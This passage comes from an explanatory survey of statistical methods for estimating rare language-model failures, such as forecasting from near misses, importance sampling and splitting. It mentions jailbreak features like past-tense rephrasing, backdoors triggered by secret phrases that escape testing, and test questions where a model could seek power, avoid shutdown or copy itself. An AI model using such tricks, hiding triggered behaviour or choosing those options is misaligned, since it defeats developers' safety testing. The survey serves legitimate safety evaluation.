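Even with a good list of features, the method is harder to apply to prompts than to switches. A switch is either on or off, but countless prompts are written in Portuguese, claim to come from a nurse and ask for a table. The tester has to pick one and assume the model would treat the rest the same way. Software testers make a similar assumption when they divide a continuous quantity such as temperature into a few ranges. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when failures depend on a sequence of events, which is a problem for long conversations.

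Testers need more runs when a failure occurs only some of the time. If the combination that causes the failure gives a prompt an elicitation probability of 20%, the tester has to run that prompt 14 times for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Doing this for every prompt in an array of 85 takes 1,190 runs, which is still manageable if software can score the responses automatically.

### Features missing from the list

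Suppose the toy system has a 31st feature that the tester doesn't know about, such as a mention of a particular company, and fails only when this feature and the original four are all present. If none of the 85 test prompts mentions the company, the system will pass them all. The tester might then conclude that no combination of four features causes a failure, but the system would still fail on inputs that contain the original four and mention the company. If five of the 85 prompts contain the original four features, and each has an independent 10% chance of mentioning the company, the chance of seeing a failure in the test is 41%.

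Tests may also miss a failure that needs more than t listed features, especially if it needs many more. In 85 tests with each feature set by a coin flip, a particular combination of five features has a 93% chance of appearing at least once, while a combination of ten has only an 8% chance.

Adding features to an array takes little extra testing, so a tester can include hundreds that probably don't matter. Thinking of the features that do matter is harder, and some of them aren't visible in the prompt, such as whether the prompt was in the model's training data. The demand profiles include a rating for how likely a question is to have appeared elsewhere, but GPT-4o can only estimate this from the question itself.

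An attacker can exploit any feature that the tester left out. A list drawn up from known jailbreaks might include role-play, foreign languages and encoded text, but miss the past tense until someone discovers that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense also works. Adding the past tense to the list protects against that attack but does not show how many other features are missing.

A tester can check whether a list of features is enough to predict failures by taking several prompts that match on every listed feature and running each one many times. If the prompts' failure rates differ by more than chance can explain, something not on the list must be affecting the model, and comparing the prompts may reveal what it is. This check works only if some of the prompts fail.

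## Can failures rarer than any seen in the test be forecast?

A test without failures can still contain near misses, which are prompts that the model handled safely but that had some probability of eliciting a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used near misses to forecast failures that had not yet occurred. As a model receives more prompts, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise. If it rises regularly, a tester can measure the trend on a small set of prompts and extrapolate to a much larger one.

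### Extending a line

The method has five steps:

1. The tester measures the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, one run of the model is enough, because the model computes a probability for each token and the product of these is the probability of the sentence. For broader behaviours, the tester has to sample many responses and count.
2. The tester converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. For example, a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.22, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37.
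3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and notes what fraction of the test prompts score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, this is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
4. The tester plots the logarithm of this fraction against the score and fits a straight line to the ten points.
5. To forecast the highest score among n prompts in use, the tester extends the line to a fraction of 1 in n and converts the score there back into a probability.

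In this invented example, a tester has run 1,000 prompts, and the ten highest scores happen to lie exactly on a line:

| Fraction of prompts at least this high | Elicitation probability | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Test (tenth highest) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Test (highest) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | −0.83 | Forecast |
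| 1 in 1 million | 32% | −0.14 | Forecast |

Each step down the table adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the exponent of the probability, from 10^−8 to 10^−4, then to 10^−2 and 10^−1. The worst prompt in the test produces the behaviour once in 10,000 responses, so a tester who took one response per prompt would almost certainly not see it. But the forecast is that 100,000 prompts will include one that produces it about 10% of the time.

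### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. One of its main theorems states that, under fairly general conditions, the highest of n independent draws follows, after rescaling, one of only three types of distribution when n is large. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that the maximum exceeds x is 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β) and μ and β are constants. When x is large, ε is tiny and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so the logarithm of the chance is approximately −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x.

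The theorem doesn't determine which of the three types applies to a language model's scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy with training. A model's loss, the average of −log p for the text it should produce, falls predictably as developers train with more computation. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so the −log p of the worst prompt might fall with n in a similar way. This analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends on whether its forecasts are accurate.

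### Three measures of risk in use

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a model that receives n prompts in use:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts. In the invented example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 10%.
- Behaviour frequency is the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the forecast in the example is 1 in 100,000.
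- Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of the n prompts produces the behaviour when the model responds once to each. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ).

In the example, the aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts averages a little over 40%, four times the worst-query risk, because the small probabilities of many prompts add up. A developer worried that someone will publish a reliable jailbreak needs the worst-query risk or the behaviour frequency, while one worried about a single disastrous response needs the aggregate risk.

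### How accurate were the forecasts?

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, all meant to extract a particular piece of harmful information. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both (the models before their training as assistants). To check forecasts of worst-query risk, they divided the prompts into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set.

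They also made forecasts with a simpler method, the log-normal baseline, which assumes the scores of all prompts follow a normal distribution. It estimates the mean and standard deviation from the whole evaluation set, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast for extreme ones.

A second experiment covered misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model for a particular application, such as medical advice or sales. Under each one, the model being tested answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose this option.

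This table gives the average size of the errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
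| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line did better on every measure, by the widest margin on behaviour frequency. Those forecasts are the most relevant to a test that finds no failures, because Jones and colleagues made them only when no prompt in the evaluation set had exceeded the threshold. The baseline's errors were also more dangerous, because it underestimated the worst-query risk for misuse 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

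An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, so these forecasts are imprecise. The errors for misaligned choices look tiny partly because the probabilities were much higher, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. On questions where no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned option the more likely one, the forecast differed from the actual probability by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline. When results were combined ten questions at a time, the forecast and the baseline did about equally well.

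Jones and colleagues give two figures for how often their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The first, 86%, is for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, and also appears in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers. The second, 72%, is for forecasts of worst-query risk across all combinations of evaluation and deployment sizes, including evaluation sets of only 100 prompts. The lower figure is expected, because small evaluation sets gave worse forecasts. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

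The 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Even if the other 72% were all wrong by a full factor of ten, the misses would have to be that large to produce an overall average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude.

Most of these results for misuse concern the probability of one exact sentence or of a key word within it. A real attacker would accept any correct answer, however the model worded it. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counting those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in the deployment set would be no worse than the worst one in the test gave an average error of 0.47,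 or a factor of 3. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the deployment set, the forecast was above 50% three quarters of the time. This is the best evidence that the method works for realistic failures, but it required up to 500 responses per prompt, and the failures were common enough to show up in samples of that size.

A red team could also use such forecasts to choose which model writes its test prompts. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who can pay for many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one, and wants the prompt with the highest elicitation probability. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

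### What the forecasts assume

The forecast requires the test prompts and the deployment prompts to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by randomly splitting a single pool of prompts, and they did not study distribution shift. They note that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

The forecasts also depend heavily on which prompts are in the evaluation set, because only ten scores determine the line. In the invented example, suppose the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, with the tenth highest unchanged. A line through these two points would reach a 10% elicitation probability at 2.7 million prompts instead of 100,000. Jones and colleagues found that averaging the forecasts of behaviour frequency from many evaluation sets halved their error, so much of the error came from chance in which prompts were sampled,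 and a tester with only one evaluation set can't average it out.

The longest extrapolations were to deployments about 1,000 times as large as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts, since this means extending the line only a little further on a logarithmic scale. However, going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, which doubles the logarithmic distance over which the line could bend. They also warn that an evaluation set may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line becomes straight.

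*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an easier test, on 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. It used 30% of the 7,725 prompts to predict how likely the rest were to include one above a given elicitation probability, and the predictions were reliable. But the predicted set was only 2.3 times as large as the one used to make the predictions, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both. The result therefore doesn't show that forecasts would hold for new requests or at a much larger scale.

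### Failures with and without near misses

In the toy system, every input that passes has an elicitation probability of exactly zero. A test without failures therefore contains no near misses and gives no trend to extrapolate, even if some of its inputs have three of the four features that together cause failure.

Suppose instead that the risk builds up gradually. An input's elicitation probability is 1 in a million with one fatal feature, 1 in 2,000 with two, 3% with three, and 50% with all four. If the tester takes one response to each of 520 inputs, they still have a 91% chance of seeing no failures. But about 25 of the inputs will have two fatal features and about two will have three. If the tester can measure the inputs' elicitation probabilities, two of the ten highest will be 3% and the other eight will be 1 in 2,000. The line through these ten scores gives a worst-query risk of about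 55% for 10,000 inputs, close to the 50% for an input with all four features.

The tester doesn't need to know which features matter, or even that there are any. The forecast works because each added feature raises the score by a fairly steady amount as inputs with that many features become rarer. It still depends on how many inputs with three fatal features the test happens to contain. If there were only one, the forecast would be 41%, and if there were three, it would be 65%. About one test in seven contains none, in which case the ten highest scores are all equal and no line can be fitted.

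A language model gives almost every response some probability above zero, so a tester can usually find ten highest scores and draw a line through them. But these scores may be unrelated to the failure that matters. For example, someone might have trained the model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. If no test prompt contains the phrase or anything like it, the line will reflect only the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, and the forecast may be misleadingly low.

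### Where the forecast error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of such forecasts into three parts:

- The rank term is the effect of chance on which scores turn up in the test and in use. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from its scale.
- The curvature term arises when the points don't lie on a straight line, and depends on the model.
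- The occupancy term arises when the deployment set contains a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. It also depends on the model, because it matters only if the model treats those inputs differently.

An earlier version of the paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, concluded that the forecasts are typically biased towards over-prediction, which is the safer direction. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that the line underestimated the worst-query risk for misuse only 34% of the time.

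Part of the bias comes from how the method plots the scores. It plots the highest of 1,000 scores as if about 1 in 1,000 prompts would reach it, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, only 1 in 1,780 would. The tenth highest is plotted almost correctly, at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 105. The line therefore tends to make the scores rise too quickly. The highest score in use is also usually more extreme than its plotted position, which partly offsets this, but the tilt of the line matters more over a long extrapolation.

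Curvature can cause an error in the same direction. If scores follow a normal distribution, 1 in 100 scores is at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 1 in 1,000 is at least 3.09 above it. A straight line through these two points gives 4.62 at 1 in 100,000, but the correct value is 4.26. Normally distributed scores still satisfy the theorem's conditions for a Gumbel maximum, so those conditions don't guarantee that a line will be accurate when extended far.

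The occupancy term can outweigh both and make the forecast far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a program had to reach a goal in small grid mazes without stepping on traps. Only 0.15% of the mazes had traps. A test of about 100 mazes would have an 86% chance of including no mazes with traps, while 2,000 mazes in use would have a 95% chance of including at least one. When the test includes none, the line through its scores describes only mazes without traps.

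They also tried the forecast on real user prompts to ChatGPT that had been labelled "toxic". For all eleven language models they tested, it under-predicted the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. Developers therefore cannot rely on the bias towards over-prediction as a safety margin.

### Training a model to be predictable

Since the shape of the line depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They fit the line to the highest scores in the test set, extend it, and measure the squared error at the most extreme scores in the deployment set. Training adjusts the model to reduce this error, called the forecastability loss. Another term in the training objective discourages changes in the model's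 ordinary behaviour.

When the division into test and deployment sets stayed fixed, the model learned to raise the scores of the test prompts without changing the others, so the training procedure draws a new division at every step. It also blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In an illustrative run without this safeguard, the forecast before training was 35% and the actual worst-case probability was 93%. After training, both were about 98%.

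The method was tested on a game in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, has to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were ordinary jailbreaks, and a few contained character strings that a computer search had found especially effective. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank by a factor of about 8. Training the model on the same prompts simply to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 20 and changed the model's ordinary behaviour far more.

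Both kinds of training reduced the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, which leaves a developer little need for an accurate forecast. In the mazes, the new method had no clear advantage in forecasting. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for training that simply minimised risk, although it did better after a simple correction to both sets of forecasts.

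Lowering all the risk scores also tends to squeeze them together, which shrinks the forecast error without making the line straighter. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore limited how far the scores could move and how much they could bunch up. With these limits, the squared error fell by a factor of 4.4 for passwords and 3.2 for the real toxic prompts, so typical errors roughly halved. Most of this improvement remained after they discounted the effect of squeezing, and the model's ordinary behaviour hardly changed. These smaller gains are more relevant than the factor of 60 for a developer who wants to forecast the risks of a model that is otherwise ready for release.

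The method can only correct for rare failures that occur in the training prompts. In the password game, the forecasts were checked on new passwords but the same kinds of attack as in training. A secret phrase that appears in neither the test nor the training prompts has no effect on the forecastability loss, so the trained model could fail on it as unpredictably as before.

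## Can rare failures be measured without waiting for them to occur?

A tester can forecast rare failures by extending a trend in near misses beyond the test. A tester can also change the test so that failures become common, count them, and correct the count for the change. Statisticians call this second method importance sampling.

Suppose the tester knows which four features make the toy system fail, and builds a test in which each of them appears in 50% of inputs instead of 10%, with the other 26 features unchanged. All four then appear together in 1 input in 16 (0.5^4), so about 32 of 520 test items fail.

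To correct for this, the tester weights each failure by the input's probability in ordinary use divided by its probability in the altered test. For every failing input the weight is 0.1^4/0.5^4 = 0.0016, because the probabilities of the other 26 features are the same in both and cancel out. Multiplying the altered test's failure rate of 1/16 by 0.0016 gives an estimated failure rate in ordinary use of 1 in 10,000, which is correct.

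In general, let D(x) again be the probability of input x in use, let Q(x) be its probability in the altered test, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it passes. The estimate is the average of f(x) × D(x)/Q(x) over the test items. It is right on average for any Q that gives every failing input some chance of appearing. With 520 items, the estimate for the toy system has a standard error of about 17%. A tester who drew inputs from ordinary use would need about 347,000 to be as precise.

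### When the tester does not know the triggers

The reduction in test items depends on altering the right features. If the tester raises three of the fatal features and one that doesn't matter, the system fails on 1 item in 80, and the test needs about 1/77 as many items as ordinary sampling. If all four guesses are wrong, the system still fails on only 1 item in 10,000. The weights then only add noise, and the test needs about seven times as many items as ordinary sampling.

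A tester who doesn't know which features matter might raise all 30 to 50%. The system would again fail on 1 item in 16, but the estimate would usually be useless. Each of the 26 harmless features would also affect the weight, multiplying it by 0.2 if present and by 1.8 if absent. A typical failing item has 13 of them and a weight of about 3 in a billion. Nearly all the weight belongs to failing items with few harmless features, like those that occur in use, and a test of 520 items will probably contain none of these. Most such tests would give a failure rate more than 100 times too low. This approach needs over 600 times as many items as ordinary sampling.

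The number of features affects how many items the tester needs, although it doesn't affect the ordinary confidence bound. Each harmless feature that the tester raises from 10% to 50% multiplies the number of items needed by about 1.64.

For the toy system, a covering array can find the triggers if they are on the tester's list of features, and importance sampling can then measure the failure rate. The tester also has to know D(x), at least for the features they alter. D(x) is easy to calculate for prompts built from templates, but nobody knows the probability that a member of the public will type a particular prompt.

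### Reaching a failure in stages

Splitting approaches a rare failure through a series of near misses. In the toy system, 5.23% of inputs have at least two of the four fatal features. Of these, 7.07% have at least three, and of those, 2.7% have all four. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the failure rate, 0.0523 × 0.0707 × 0.027 = 0.0001. Each of the three is large enough to estimate from a modest sample:

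1. The tester draws 1,000 inputs from the ordinary distribution and keeps the 52 or so that have at least two fatal features.
2. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again and makes random changes to each copy, undoing any change that leaves it with fewer than two fatal features. If the changes follow the original distribution, the copies become a varied sample of inputs with at least two. About 71 of them have at least three.
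3. The tester copies and changes those 71 in the same way, and about 27 of the new 1,000 have all four.

If the copies were fully independent, these 3,000 inputs would give as precise an estimate as about 149,000 ordinary ones. Real savings are smaller because copies resemble the inputs they came from and the tester has to run the system again after each change.

The tester needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to failing, but doesn't need to know the triggers. The original toy system has no such score, because every input that passes has an elicitation probability of zero. In the version where risk builds up gradually, the tester could use the elicitation probability as the score.

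### A few inputs cause most of the failures

Importance sampling works best when failures are concentrated on a recognisable group of inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in school mathematics problems, using nine templates based on GSM8K, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. To remove errors due to chance, they took several responses to each version and counted a failure only if the most common answer was wrong or there was a tie.

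In one problem template, someone juggles 168 balls, half of which are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. When the fraction is 2/7, 24 balls are blue, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (set to reason only briefly) answered 12. That fraction accounted for about 82% of the model's failures on the template. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43, and the number 35 accounted for 81% of its failures on another template. For a third model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 86% of the failures on a problem about coffee came from versions where the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. The model treated the 1 as a cup and needlessly converted it to teaspoons. Failures were more evenly spread for some other combinations of model and template.

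The tester doesn't have to spot these values in advance. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which learns the altered distribution from failures:

1. The tester starts with the original distribution and runs a batch of inputs.
2. Among the failures, the tester counts how often each name or number occurs, using the weights D(x)/Q(x) to correct for any changes already made.
3. The tester moves the probability of each name or number a little towards its share of the failures, and runs another batch.
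4. After ten rounds, the tester mixes in some of the original distribution, so that no input becomes impossible, and uses the result for importance sampling.

In the toy system, a first batch of 50,000 inputs would contain about five failures. All of them would have the four fatal features, while any other feature would usually appear in at most one, so the method would soon learn which features to raise. But with batches of 520, the first batch would probably contain no failures, and the method would have nothing to learn from. The method reduces the number of inputs needed to measure a failure rate once some failures have occurred, but it still requires waiting for the first ones.

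Kim and colleagues report their largest saving, a factor of 156, for Gemini on the template with the number 35, using a vote over 16 responses. With a vote over four responses, the saving on the same template was a factor of about 1.1. Most of the other savings were between 1 and 10, and a few were slightly below 1, meaning ordinary sampling was more efficient. These figures assume the best choice of batch size, which a tester might not know beforehand. Kim and colleagues expect less benefit when failures are diffuse or when the tester takes only one response per input.

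"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Most of the failure rates Kim and colleagues could measure were higher than that. On the first template, the rates ranged from about 1 in 3,900 for gpt-oss-20b to 1 in 1,600 for Qwen. When a model never failed in a million samples, the researchers could give only an upper bound on its failure rate, about 1 in 190,000.

### Searching the inputs or the activations

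A template comes with a list of the things that can vary. In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied a harder case, in which inputs are token sequences drawn from a specified distribution and the model fails if it picks one particular token as the most likely to come next. They compared two approaches on tiny models with one, two or four layers, for which they could find the true failure probabilities by running 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each of eight distributions.

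The first method, input search, looks for sequences that make the model output the target token, then reweights them as in ordinary importance sampling. The second works with activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Wu and Hilton's version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the output. It splits each set of activations into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, and some may produce the target token even if none of the thousand inputs did.

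The same method works on the toy system. Among 1,000 inputs, about ten have the first two fatal features and about ten have the other two. If the tester pairs the first half of each input with the second half of every input, about 100 of the million combinations have all four features, which gives the correct failure rate of 1 in 10,000. This works only if the two halves are independent. If the first two features usually occurred with the other two, the true failure rate would be much higher than the estimate.

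Wu and Hilton found that input search gave better estimates than QLD. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found that the ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton measured error as q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where q is the true probability and p is the estimate. The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Input search often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester measuring an unknown failure rate doesn't have.

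Parulekar and Liu therefore designed a family of penalties that stay finite at zero and let the tester choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates. These are proper scoring rules, which means that nobody can improve their expected score by misreporting their best estimate. In the balanced version, an estimate that is m times the truth gets a penalty of about 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), so an estimate ten times too high gets the same penalty as one ten times too low.

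The same paper also tested a new method that applies splitting to activations. It scores each activation by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the most likely other token. The method gradually moves a population of activations towards the point where the target token becomes the most likely, while keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. With the balanced penalty, this method did best on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third. QLD did better with a penalty that weights underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare tokens.

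QLD tends to err on the high side, which a safety tester might reasonably prefer, but its overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens, where a developer would most want to know whether an alarm is real. The new method's errors varied more from token to token, and it made some severe underestimates when the fitted distribution missed rare activations. The failures in this benchmark are also much simpler than real ones. Choosing an unusual next token is a single step, whereas a harmful response can run to hundreds of tokens and take many different forms.

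### Rare responses to one prompt

Testers have had more success with the narrower problem of estimating the elicitation probability of one fixed prompt. Importance sampling is easier here because a language model assigns a probability to every token it produces, so the tester can calculate exactly how likely a response is under the original model and under an altered one that fails more often.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses unsafe versions of a model to estimate how often the original produces harmful responses. The tester makes an unsafe version by steering, or adding numbers to the model's activations that push it towards the harmful behaviour. The tester then samples responses from the unsafe version, picks out the harmful ones and weights each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The results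 matched those of direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. With 500 responses from the original model, a tester would have a 5% chance of seeing any failure.

The weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight of the response is 1.05^100, or about 131. The altered model therefore has to fail often, in the same ways as the original, and in similar proportions.

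The estimate can be far too low if the altered model rarely produces the original model's most common type of failure. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, with probabilities of 1 in 100,000 for type A and 9 in 100,000 for type B, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The altered model produces type A 20% of the time but type B only once in a million responses. In a sample of 500, the tester sees about 100 type A failures, each with a weight of 0.00005, and estimates a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. This result looks reliable because there are many failures with equal weights, but it is a tenth of the true rate. If the sample also includes a type B failure, that failure has a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to 18%. Almost every individual test would therefore give the wrong rate, even though the average over many tests would be correct.

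Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and warn that the weights in a sample can't rule it out. Their method trains the altered model instead of steering it. One part of the training objective makes the failure more likely, and another discourages the model from concentrating on a few ways of failing. Since the failure is too rare to learn from, the training uses a substitute that occurs more often. For example, if the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the substitute might be any attempt to issue a delete command. Including some harmless responses in the substitute is a minor problem, because the tester can discard them later. Leaving out some kinds of failure is worse, because training may then make those kinds even rarer.

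Yang and colleagues tested this method on two small models, GPT-2 and a version of Gemma 2, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. Individual estimates were still rough. For GPT-2, with 128 responses per estimate, 95% of the estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

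### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often still have the less safe version of a model from before its last round of safety training. They can compare the two versions' probabilities for each next token and reverse the change that training made. By varying how far they reverse it, they get a series of models ranging from the safe version, through the earlier one, to versions that fail often.

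Logit-path extrapolation uses this series to estimate rates too low to measure directly. The tester measures the failure rate at several points where failures are common, plots its logarithm and extends a straight line to the original model. Its developers tested whether the method could predict which harmful requests Qwen 3 4B would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts, using requests the model had refused 100 times in a row. The method did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses, and better than importance sampling.

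Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reduce the number of points to one. In their main example, a programmer asks Qwen3-8B for code that compares two secret passwords. An ordinary comparison may take slightly longer when more of the characters match, which can help an attacker guess the secret, so the model should use a special function that avoids this. After training to do so, it typically made no mistakes in 2,000 responses. To measure how rarely it fails, the tester takes three steps:

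1. Amplify. The tester reverses the effect of the training by different amounts to create the series of models.
2. Locate. The tester measures how far each model's responses have moved from those of the earlier version. This requires no one to judge the responses, and it indicates where failures should be common but not so common that the line starts to flatten.
3. Estimate. The tester takes 1,024 responses at that point and judges them. The share of failures gives the height of the line. The slope comes from the failures' token probabilities, which show how quickly each failure becomes less likely as the model moves back towards the safe version.

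In the example, 124 of the 1,024 responses, or about 12%, were failures. The chosen point was 5.5 steps away from the safe model, where one step is the change that training made. If the slope were 1.7 per step (an invented figure), the estimated failure rate of the safe model would be 0.12 × e^(−5.5 × 1.7), or about 1 in 96,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and task, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the count. They could also reweight the same responses by importance sampling, which doesn't require a straight line. The table shows both kinds of estimate, divided by the direct count, for five of the harder tasks, in which the model wrote whole functions. The second column gives the share of the original model's failures that also appeared among the altered model's.

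| Failure rate by direct count | Failures also found in the altered model | Straight line | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,300 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 1 in 12,500 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 1 in 260 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1 in 5,300 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

When the altered model failed in different ways from the original, as in the example with types A and B, reweighting gave estimates ranging from 77 times too low to 11 times too high. The straight line did better, although one of its estimates was eight times too low. When the two models failed in the same ways, reweighting was more accurate. But a tester can't know which situation applies without first collecting failures from the original model, which is what these methods are meant to avoid. A large disagreement between the two estimates does warn the tester that at least one of them is wrong.

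The method mainly reduces judging rather than computing. On the shorter tasks, it needed about 14,000 judged responses in total, compared with 56,000 for a form of importance sampling that also chooses its altered model by judging responses. It generated another 36,000 unjudged responses to find the right point. All 41 comparisons involve short pieces of code from one family of models, and the failures were common enough for a direct count to find at least five. Whether the line stays straight for rarer failures is unknown.

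### Splitting responses instead of changing the model

Weighted ensemble sampling avoids the problem of different failures by sampling only from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to half-finished responses. The model starts many responses to the same prompt and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the tester groups the responses by how likely they seem to end in a failure, then copies responses in the likelier groups and drops some from the others. The model continues each copy separately.

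Every response carries a weight to keep the estimate correct. Suppose eight unfinished responses each have a weight of 1/8, and only one looks promising. The tester makes four copies of it, each with a weight of 1/32, and replaces the other seven with four drawn from those seven, each with a weight of 7/32, so the weights still add up to 1. Each copy of the promising response that ends in a failure adds 1/32 to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the responses, but bad groups waste effort.

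In one experiment, a small model trained on children's stories had a 1 in 81,000 chance of continuing a story in a toxic way. The method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling with the best grouping, which used the model's activations early in the response and a toxicity score later on. Grouping by the toxicity score alone made the method less than half as efficient as direct sampling, because the start of a story usually gives little sign of how it will end. With random groups, 91% of the estimates were zero.

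Liu and colleagues also tried jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. With about 1,000 responses per estimate, the method's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for their implementation of the steering method from *Estimating Tail Risks*. But these harmful responses had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which direct sampling could also measure fairly easily.

Weighted ensemble sampling also lets the tester reuse the responses if the definition of a failure changes. A model altered to produce one kind of harm may hardly ever produce another. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, so that more stories counted, the estimates from the steered model became 58% too low. Those from weighted ensemble sampling with the better groupings stayed within about 2% of the correct value.

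A related approach is to edit finished responses. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a response at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and keep or reject the new version by a rule that favours responses with the unusual property. They used this method to study how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. The method works best when small edits can bring a response gradually closer to the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found none with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

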